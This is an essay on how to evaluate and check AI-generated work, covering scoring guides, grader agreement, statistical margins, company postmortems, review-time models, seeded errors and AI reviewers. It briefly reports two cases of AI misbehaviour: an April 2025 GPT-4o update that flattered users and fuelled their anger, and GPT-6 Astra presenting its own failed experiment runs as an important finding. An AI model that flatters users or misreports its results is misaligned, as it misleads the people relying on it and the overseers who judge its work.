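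The team then turns the common failures into a scoring guide, preferably with yes-or-no questions. "Does every revenue figure come from the three-month column?" is easier to answer consistently than "How accurate is the brief, from 1 to 5?" The guide also has to define a pass, and the result can depend heavily on that definition. In an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9 (Fortune, 2026), models in late 2025 reached 7, or "minimally sufficient" without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%.

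A brief can also fail on any one of its nine figures. If the AI system gets each figure right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all nine will be right in only 83% of briefs. The gap between these two rates can be much wider on large tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model in a test built on multi-week office projects, but it met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. A manager who sees only the share of criteria met may badly underestimate how many briefs need correcting.

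Before anyone relies on the guide, two people should grade the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they grade 100 briefs and each passes 90. They agree on 85 passes and 5 failures, which makes 90% agreement. That sounds good, but two people who each passed 90% of the briefs at random would agree 82% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

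A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two graders failed 15 briefs between them but agreed on only 5, so they need to discuss the other 10 and reword the guide.

Ordinary software can then compare the nine figures with the filings and test the links. An AI system can grade matters of judgment, such as whether the conclusion follows from the figures. AI graders have their own biases, so the team first compares their grades with those of the human graders. After that, the team reruns the whole set whenever the prompt, the model or the source documents change. Suppliers also change their products, and customers don't always notice, so it makes sense to rerun the set occasionally even if the team has changed nothing.

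### Criteria drift

Graders often change their standard as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners grade the output of an AI system that picked out names from tweets. The practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the system tended to produce. The researchers concluded that nobody can settle all the criteria in advance, because people partly work out what they want by grading.

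Some of this drift improves the evaluation. A grader of company briefs might check only accuracy at first, then add a question about one-off gains after reading a draft that left out the sale of a building. But the grader judged the earlier briefs without that question, so the overall score mixes two standards. Other drift is harder to defend, such as when a grader has read thirty briefs with an overconfident last sentence and stops objecting to it.

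Careful reading doesn't seem to prevent a reviewer's standard from shifting. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. He expected his standard to move, so he wrote down four things before he started and used a script to check himself. The script showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one judge and eight reports, but Congdon and McQueen (2000) also found shifts in a much larger study of exam marking, in which 16 trained markers graded the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. Ten of the markers were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

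A team can limit the damage by regrading the first batch once the guide has settled, shuffling the order of the outputs, and slipping in a few that the grader has already marked. When the guide changes, the team also needs to rescore the old system's outputs. If the old system scored 90% under the old guide and the new system scores 86% under a stricter one, the new system may still be better, but the team can't tell until it scores both under the same guide.

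### The two methods side by side

| | Editorial review | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One piece of work that is about to go out | The system, on tasks of a certain kind |
| What it costs | A reader's time for every item | Much work at the start, then less for each run, plus upkeep |
| What it misses | How often a defect occurs, and small changes in that rate | Defects without a scoring rule, and situations that the tasks leave out |
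| Who can repeat it | Another reader with the same sources, who may judge differently | Anyone with the tasks, the guide and the same version of the system |
| When it fails | The reader is rushed, trusts the draft or doesn't open the sources | The tasks no longer resemble the work, the rules are wrong or the sample is too small |

Some evaluations combine the two by having people review each piece of work on a fixed set of tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare every deliverable with one that a paid professional produced and judge whether the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system at the test's release. Newer models have come out since. Human evaluators can catch defects that nobody anticipated, but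 they have to review a full set of work for each new model.

### How precise a score is

A test score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, so it would vary somewhat even if nothing about the system changed. For a pass rate *p* on *n* separate tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a pass rate of 92% on 400 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89.3% to 94.7%. A drop to 91% the next month would mean four more failed tasks, which could easily be chance.

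Comparing two scores is harder still, because both are uncertain. If the team uses 400 new tasks each month, the margin of error for the difference between the two months is about 3.8 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop from 92% to 91%, the team would need roughly 12,000 tasks each month. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tasks.

| Number of tasks | Margin at a 92% pass rate |
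|---|---|
| 63 | 6.7 points |
| 400 | 2.7 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |

Small published tests can also be too imprecise to rank models with similar scores. In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) compared 17 models on programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. The simple margin is 6.7 points, so the order of these three means little. Cost is a much better reason to choose between them, since all 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5.

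Even 6.7 points is probably too small a margin for that test, because the 63 runs covered only 21 different tasks, and repeating a task provides less information than trying a new one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error, on which the margin depends.

Some companies publish margins of error with their scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, on a test of work in banking, law and consulting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. These margins are too wide to be sure that Sonnet did better, which a reader who saw only the ranking would not know.

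A team can learn more from 400 tasks by giving the same ones to the old and new versions. Suppose the new version fails 9 tasks that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed. The score drops by one point, as before, but the margin of error for the difference is now about 1.8 points instead of 3.8. The drop could still be due to chance, which would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about four times in ten. However, someone can now read the outputs for the 14 tasks whose results changed. If all nine new failures come from the six-month column, the team has found a likely fault that the score alone could not establish.

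The margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. It doesn't account for a wrong scoring rule or for tasks that no longer resemble the work. A pass rate also doesn't measure how serious each error is. Perrett and colleagues point out that a misspelled command and a deleted database each count as one failure in a typical test, although no company would treat them as equal.

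### Faults that people noticed first

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Tests on fixed sets of tasks generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time with each model before release had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

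When the metrics and the testers' impressions conflicted, OpenAI relied on the metrics. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The metrics were a poor guide because none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test may even have favoured the update because it was sycophantic, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

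The testers deserve only some credit, because their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have felt that a model was slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they often say so before a release, the feeling is weak evidence, but a company should probably delay the release if they rarely say it. An office could find out how reliable such remarks are by writing them down before it adopts a new model or prompt and checking later which ones were right.

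In summer 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models' answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. The company began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations hadn't detected the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task.

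Almost any reader would have noticed some of the symptoms. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another sent requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Others saw nothing unusual, so the public reports contradicted each other.

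Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. An office can make the same mistake if it tests the AI system on clean filings in one program while its analysts use another that shortens long documents. The test score may be accurate but not apply to the briefs clients receive.

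A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | What earlier checks found | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default, for faster answers | Slightly worse results and much less waiting | Users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| March 26: deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated it every turn | Nothing, despite code reviews, automatic tests and staff use | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause |
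| April 16: an instruction to keep answers short | No decline in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop |

Each change showed a different limit of evaluation. Anthropic's tests had shown the drawback of less reasoning, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The tests before the April 16 release apparently left out the tasks that shorter answers harmed most.

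These accounts come from the companies responsible, which chose what to disclose and stress what they have since improved. The accounts are good evidence that evaluations can miss serious faults, but they can't show how often this happens, because a company has little reason to publish a long account of an update that failed its tests and was never released.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmark scores can also conflict with the judgment of people who grade complete pieces of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

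*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October version of the study in which the leading models met an average of 65% of the items in a grading guide. The items are the ones on which Epoch would judge an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. The models may have met the easier items and missed the ones that matter most. If a person had submitted the work, every task would have led to a rejection or a request for changes.

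The defects in the October study help explain why an automatic test might give a higher score. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but did not let them produce enough text, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked for a completed experiment and a clearly stated finding would have passed the work. Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart with relevant information but far too much of it, despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

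Earlier in 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI had a similar experience with an article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from data he supplied. In his assessment, which Epoch published, the draft looked acceptable on the surface but was "off" in style, factual accuracy and other ways. He would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A checklist could cover the factual errors, but it's hard to write rules for every reason an editor gives up on a draft.

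Epoch's results also have limits. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the October study had 11 tasks, so one unusual result could move a model's average by several points. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The finding therefore doesn't show that the models could do none of Epoch's work.

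A model that leads a test overall can still be weak in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

A single index can hide differences between kinds of work. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A software company choosing by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Public scores are useful for deciding which models to try, but a company still needs to test the best candidates on its own tasks.

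### Changes that readers cannot see

Readers are poor at noticing small changes in how often a rare error occurs. Suppose a new prompt doubles the share of briefs with revenue from the wrong period, from 1% to 2%. An analyst who reviews 20 briefs a month and catches every such error would find one about every five months before the change and every two and a half months after it. Two errors close together, or a year without any, might be due to chance.

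To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that change, a team would need about 2,300 briefs from each version, which is nearly ten years of the analyst's reviews. The team can generate that many for an evaluation. Software can check the revenue in every brief without anyone reading it, because revenue has a known right answer and US companies file their main figures in a machine-readable form. Omissions would be harder to count, because someone has to decide what each client needed to know.

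Suppose 0.8% of answers are faulty, roughly the rate of Anthropic's first bug in 2025. If the faults are spread evenly, someone who reads 50 answers has only a one-in-three chance of seeing one. An ordinary evaluation would struggle too, because such a fault can lower the pass rate by at most 0.8 points. The team needs either a very large sample or a check for the particular symptom. After a bug that produced Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, which could reveal the problem even if the overall score didn't change.

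An evaluation can also help find a cause. By April 2026, Claude Code's users had good reason to think something was wrong, but they couldn't see that three changes had affected different people at different times. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time, reran the tests, and found that the request for short answers had done harm. A reader could not have isolated that cause from finished work, because each answer came from all the instructions together.

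People's impressions can also be wrong, even when many people share them. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked a model that the company soon withdrew. Readers may remember one striking mistake better than fifty sound briefs, or judge a new model more kindly because they have heard it is good. A blind comparison removes some of this bias because the reader grades outputs from the old and new systems in random order, without knowing which is which.

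Only a test with known answers can measure how well someone spots AI-generated content. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a December 2026 study in which US adults judged whether images were AI-generated. They identified about 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. A picture editor who used to be good at this might not realise that they no longer are, because nothing alerts them when an image fools them.

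A 2023 dispute shows how both impressions and scores can mislead. Many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, suggested that they were just noticing more faults as they used it more. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then tested the March and June versions and reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, which seemed to strongly support the users.

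Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, re-examined the test in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Every number in it was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was much good at telling the difference. The study that ran the test also reported that far less of the newer version's code would run as supplied, but this was because the model had started to put formatting marks around the code. Including some non-prime numbers and reading a few of the programs would have exposed these flaws.

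## How much checking is enough?

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves, on average, more than a minute of trouble later. Lijo builds a simple model on this idea, borrowing from Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s how best to search for things like submarines. A reviewer looking for a defect has a similar problem, because the defect may not be there.

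### When a check pays

The model needs four numbers. The example values are Lijo's, apart from the error rate, which varies below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the AI's draft contains a defect | varies |
| *k* | Average time it takes to find a defect that is there | 5 minutes |
| *R* | Time to repair a defect before the draft goes out | 10 minutes |
| *c* | Time that an escaped defect costs someone later | 600 minutes |

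Koopman's search law describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the target is. For a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes, it gives:

chance of finding a defect that is there = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

When *k* is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of defects, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%.

The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about *q*/*k*. Each defect found saves *c* − *R* minutes, because someone repairs it now instead of dealing with the consequences later. The first minute therefore saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average, which is more than the minute it costs only if:

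*q* > *k* / (*c* − *R*)

In the example, this threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a smaller share of drafts contain a defect, checking takes more time than it saves.

Later minutes are worth less, because the reviewer has probably found any defect by then. After *V* minutes, the value of one more has shrunk by a factor of e^(−*V*/*k*). The reviewer should stop when it has fallen to exactly one minute, which happens at:

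best checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / threshold)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. It grows slowly, so doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% adds only three and a half minutes of checking.

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Defects that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
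| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped defect takes only an hour to fix, as it might on an internal slide, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%. A reviewer could then reasonably send out drafts with a 5% error rate without checking them.

### Faster work or cleaner work

In the model, the same number of defects escape at any error rate above the threshold, as the last column of the table shows. An AI system that makes errors in 2% of drafts instead of 20% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the client receives just as many wrong figures.

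This happens because the reviewer responds to a better system by checking less. In each case, they stop when the chance that the draft still has a defect falls to 0.85%, because below that another minute of checking isn't worth the time. Worse drafts take longer to reach that point. Quality improves only once the AI system's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

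Faster checking lets fewer defects through. Suppose the draft gives the filing and column for each figure, and this halves the average time to find a defect to 2.5 minutes. The threshold also halves, to 0.42%, so about 4 defects escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The best check of a draft with a 10% error rate shortens from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. With a 1% error rate, the best check lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was barely worthwhile is now clearly worthwhile. The total time, including the time later spent on escaped defects, falls in both cases.

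A company that wants fewer errors to reach its clients may gain more from output that is easy to check than from a more accurate model. Accuracy scores can also be a poor guide to how much checking time a better model will save. When the threshold is below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves the same amount of checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first improvement looks ten times larger on a leaderboard.

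### The price of too much trust

The formula assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, but a reviewer might believe that only 2% of drafts contain a defect when 20% do.

| Average minutes per draft | Reviewer who knows the rate is 20% | Reviewer who believes it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Repairs | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Later cost of escaped defects | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 22.8 | 56.3 |

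The trusting reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but lets through ten times as many defects, and dealing with those makes the total time 33.5 minutes longer. After Lijo misled the AI reviewer about the error rate, it looked up fewer lines and also let more errors through.

Trusting an AI system too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per draft. A team that doesn't know its system's error rate should therefore assume a high one until it has better evidence.

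A reviewer can also check too little without being wrong about anything. If an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes of the client's and company's time but only 60 of the analyst's, checking is worthwhile for the analyst only when the error rate is above 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the company would want nearly nine minutes of checking per draft, but the analyst would sensibly do none. About 50 defects would then escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5.

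*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in a related model, in which workers also choose whether to use AI at all. Checking time rises smoothly from zero in Lijo's model, but in this one a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from doing the task by hand to handing it to AI, with or without a check. Access to AI then makes good checkers more valuable to their employer and can make poor checkers less valuable, even if everyone acts rationally. This is a mathematical result, so it shows that this split is possible but not how often it happens.

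### What the model leaves out

Lijo's model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs never introduce new defects, and that the reviewer never mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one. It also assumes that the reviewer sets aside a fixed time and uses all of it. Each of these assumptions sometimes fails in real reviews. Repairs can introduce new defects, for example, as happened in the court filings that gained false quotations during revision.

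The finding that defects escape at a constant rate depends most on Koopman's search law. When Lijo simulated other relationships between checking time and the chance of finding a defect, the logarithm rule failed and the rate drifted as the AI system improved. The warning about trust held up better, since too much trust never slowed the work or let fewer defects escape in any of the 12 simulated comparisons.

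The result also changes a little if the reviewer stops at the first defect instead of reading to the end. The share of drafts that go out with a defect then rises slightly as the AI system improves, from 0.60% when its error rate is 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

Koopman's law also does not allow for searches that can be finished, such as comparing the brief's nine figures with the filings, so it fits a search for omissions better.

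The hardest number to estimate is *c*, which the model does not measure. Because *c* is an average, a few disasters can raise it far above the typical loss. If 99 out of 100 escaped defects take 100 minutes each to resolve and the last leads to a dispute that takes 50,000 minutes, the average is about 600 minutes. A team that has seen only the first 99 would estimate it at 100 and set its threshold at 5.6% instead of 0.85%. A company that could not survive the dispute should check more than the average alone would justify.

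The model also treats *k* as fixed, whereas people may search less attentively when errors are rare. Its two most useful predictions, that better AI leaves the rate of escaped defects unchanged and that easier checking lowers it, are untested. The formula is useful for thinking about where to spend checking time, but a team shouldn't use it to set exact review times.

### What it takes to justify not checking

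A team that wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. It can get this by auditing the AI system's drafts before anyone corrects them. If an audit of *n* drafts finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is below 5% when *q* is greater than about 3/*n*.

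A hundred clean audits therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. In the example, where the threshold is 0.85%, the team needs 352. The number grows quickly with the stakes:

| Cost of an escaped defect | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | about 3,600 |

Even a good AI system will often fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, would get through 352 audits without a defect only about a quarter of the time. If the team allows one defect, it needs to audit about 560 drafts. It should choose the number of audits and allowed defects in advance, because a team that keeps adding audits until the result looks good will eventually accept a system it should have rejected.

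An analyst who writes 20 briefs a month would take almost a year and a half to produce 352. A formal evaluation is much quicker, but if software scores it, the result covers only the defects that the software can detect. Auditors miss defects too. If they catch only 80% of them, 352 clean audits show that the error rate is below about 1.1%, and that limit is above the threshold.

The audited drafts must also resemble the work that will go unchecked, because small differences can matter a great deal. A company's first-quarter report has no separate year-to-date column, since the quarter and the year to date are the same period. An AI system that tends to pick the wrong column could write hundreds of error-free briefs from first-quarter reports and then start making errors with the next quarter's. The fourth quarter is another problem because US companies usually report it only as part of the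 full year, so someone has to subtract the first nine months.

The drafts should also differ from each other. If all 352 briefs cover the same three companies, they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 352. The team has to start counting again after changing the model or prompt, or for a new type of client.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Teams that keep checking need to know how many defects their reviewers miss. One way to estimate this is to plant known defects, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch. Software testers did this in the 1970s, borrowing the idea from an American air-defence system that used a similar technique to keep radar operators alert.

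Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a month's briefs. The reviewer catches 16 of them (80%) and also finds 12 real defects. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, the briefs contained about 12/0.8 = 15 real defects, and the reviewer missed about 3. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would mean between 13 and 21 real defects.

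A larger problem is that seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review chip-design code. For 42 designs, each model reviewed one version with a real bug, usually one that an AI system had made while writing the code, and one version with an artificial bug, made by a small change. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial bug in 9 of 504. Anyone who estimated the miss rate from the artificial bugs would have put it at about a third of the rate for real ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug typically changes one visible symbol, while an AI system's own bug sits in code written to look right. The reviewers were AI models, but people could easily be misled in the same way.

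The result also depends on which errors the manager chooses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors, and nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar test with 100 planted errors, in which every system had trouble with omissions. It warns that nobody knows how well planted errors represent naturally occurring ones.

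Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong figures and 30% of omissions. A manager who plants only wrong figures will measure a catch rate of 90%, but if real defects are split evenly between the two types, the true rate is 60%. The best defects to plant are probably real ones that earlier audits found, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. For instance, a manager could recreate the omission of the building sale by deleting the sentence that mentions it.

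Seeding can also change how reviewers work. They may read more carefully if they know about the seeds, and the seeds make errors more common, which by itself helps people find them. The manager also has to keep a list of the seeds and remove any that the reviewer missed, or a wrong figure will reach the client.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same work separately can provide an estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 defects in a long report, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, which suggests that they catch about two thirds of all defects. If their 10 defects are two thirds of the total, the total is 15:

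12 × 10 / 8 = 15

If one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defects. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one is still hidden. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch. Software researchers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

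The estimate is sensitive to small changes. If the two reviewers had found only 6 of the same defects, the formula would give 20 defects, 4 of them hidden. A common correction for small numbers, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 14.9 in the original example, so it makes little difference there.

The method works only if finding a defect is equally likely for every defect and if one reviewer's finds don't affect the other's. Several things can go wrong:

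| What happens | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Some defects are obvious and others very hard to see | Too low, because both reviewers find the obvious ones |
| The second reviewer sees the first one's notes | Too low, because the overlap is larger than it should be |
| One reviewer concentrates on figures, the other on text | Too high, because they have few defects in common |
| A reviewer marks correct figures as wrong | Too high, because false alarms rarely overlap |

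The most dangerous problem with AI output is that both reviewers can miss the same errors. If neither opens the filings, they may find the same 12 visible errors, conclude that nothing is hidden, and miss that Company A's revenue covers six months. Two runs of the same AI model are a poor substitute for two reviewers because the model tends to repeat its answers. When Mahmud asked three models to judge the same code five times, all five answers agreed in more than 90% of cases, so most of a model's errors would appear in every run.

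False alarms inflate the estimate. If the second reviewer also marks three correct figures as wrong, the formula gives 12 × 13 / 8 = 19.5 errors instead of 15. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they estimated how often parts of a very long AI-written proof relied on one another. Their text searches produced false matches, which pushed the estimates 14% to 22% above the true number.

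In software reviews, capture-recapture models usually underestimate the number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found this tendency in software engineering data, and it was strongest with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found the same tendency in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and proposed correcting the estimate with data from past reviews. For a manager with two reviewers, an estimate of one hidden defect therefore probably means at least one.

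### How review limits the time saved

Checking every output limits how much time AI can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work from 44 occupations, estimated how long experts take to do a task and to review an AI system's attempt at it. For the 220 published tasks, doing the task took 404 minutes on average and reviewing it took 109. If someone reviews every output for that long, even an AI system that does perfect work instantly can make the job at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

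OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times as fast as an expert, in roughly four and a half minutes. Graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered what would happen if an expert reviewed each draft and redid the other 61% from scratch:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would have been slower than not using AI.

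The assumption that experts redo every rejected draft from scratch is pessimistic. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and such a draft may need only small corrections. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the lower limit on the speedup from GPT-5 and 3.56, which assumes that repairs take no time, as the upper limit. Newer models do better work, which raises the lower limit. If experts accepted 80% of drafts and redid the rest, the job would go about 2.1 times as fast. But the upper limit would hardly change, because it depends almost entirely on the 109 minutes of review. Halving the review time would roughly double that limit.

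The 109-minute figure is uncertain because it comes from graders who were judging the work for a test, and a manager who knows the client might need less time. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, although other experts checked them. The comparison is also a little unfair to AI, because it leaves out the time that companies spend reviewing people's work. On the other hand, it assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts were "catastrophic".

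*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports times for experts who did the same 220 tasks with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. They took about 23% less time on average than experts without AI, counting prompting, waiting, review and correction. That makes them about 1.3 times as fast, near the bottom of Lijo's range. Different people worked with and without AI, which may explain some of the difference. Newer models might save more time.

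The time saved doesn't seem to have come from careless work. An AI judge compared both groups' work with that of another model, GLM 5.2. The judge rated GLM 5.2's work as equal or better about half as often against experts who had used AI as against those who hadn't. But a judge that compares two finished documents can miss a wrong figure, just as a hurried reviewer can, and the comparison did not count the remaining defects.

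## Can AI systems do the checking?

Ordinary software can take over some checks completely. AI reviewers catch many other defects at very little cost, but they miss too many to be the only check on work where an error would do serious harm. A second AI reviewer helps less than one might expect, because AI systems tend to miss the same defects.

### Tests, AI reviewers and proofs

A pass means something different for an automatic test, an AI reviewer and a machine-checked proof. An automatic test applies fixed rules. An AI reviewer reads a piece of work and comments on it, much as a colleague would. A machine-checked proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program always behaves in a stated way, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms every step.

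| Check | Example for the three-company brief | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Compare each revenue figure with the company's machine-readable filing | The figures match | Anything without a rule |
| AI reviewer | Read the brief alongside the filings and the client's request | This reviewer found nothing to object to | Anything it overlooked |
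| Machine-checked proof | Prove that the spreadsheet calculates margins correctly | The formula works for every number it accepts | The numbers someone typed in |

A test gives the same result every time, so a team should prefer one to an AI reviewer wherever it can write a clear rule. For all 30 companies Lijo sampled, the figures in the machine-readable filings also appeared on the printed statements. An office that only wanted to catch wrong figures could therefore use a test instead of an AI reviewer.

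AI reviewers are more useful for problems that are hard to put into rules, such as a conclusion that the figures don't support. Proofs work only for properties that someone can state mathematically, so they can't be used for most office work, such as checking whether a brief answers the client's question.

### How many defects AI reviewers catch

The best evidence comes from software, where a project's history often shows which changes contained bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test built from bugs that human reviewers had pointed out and programmers had then addressed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, which gave them 1,800 review tasks from 100 projects. AI reviewers examined those pull requests, and a panel of AI models judged whether each review mentioned the known bug. The share of bugs detected rose steadily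 from 47.7% as newer models came out. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed different kinds of work. They did better when given more computing power.

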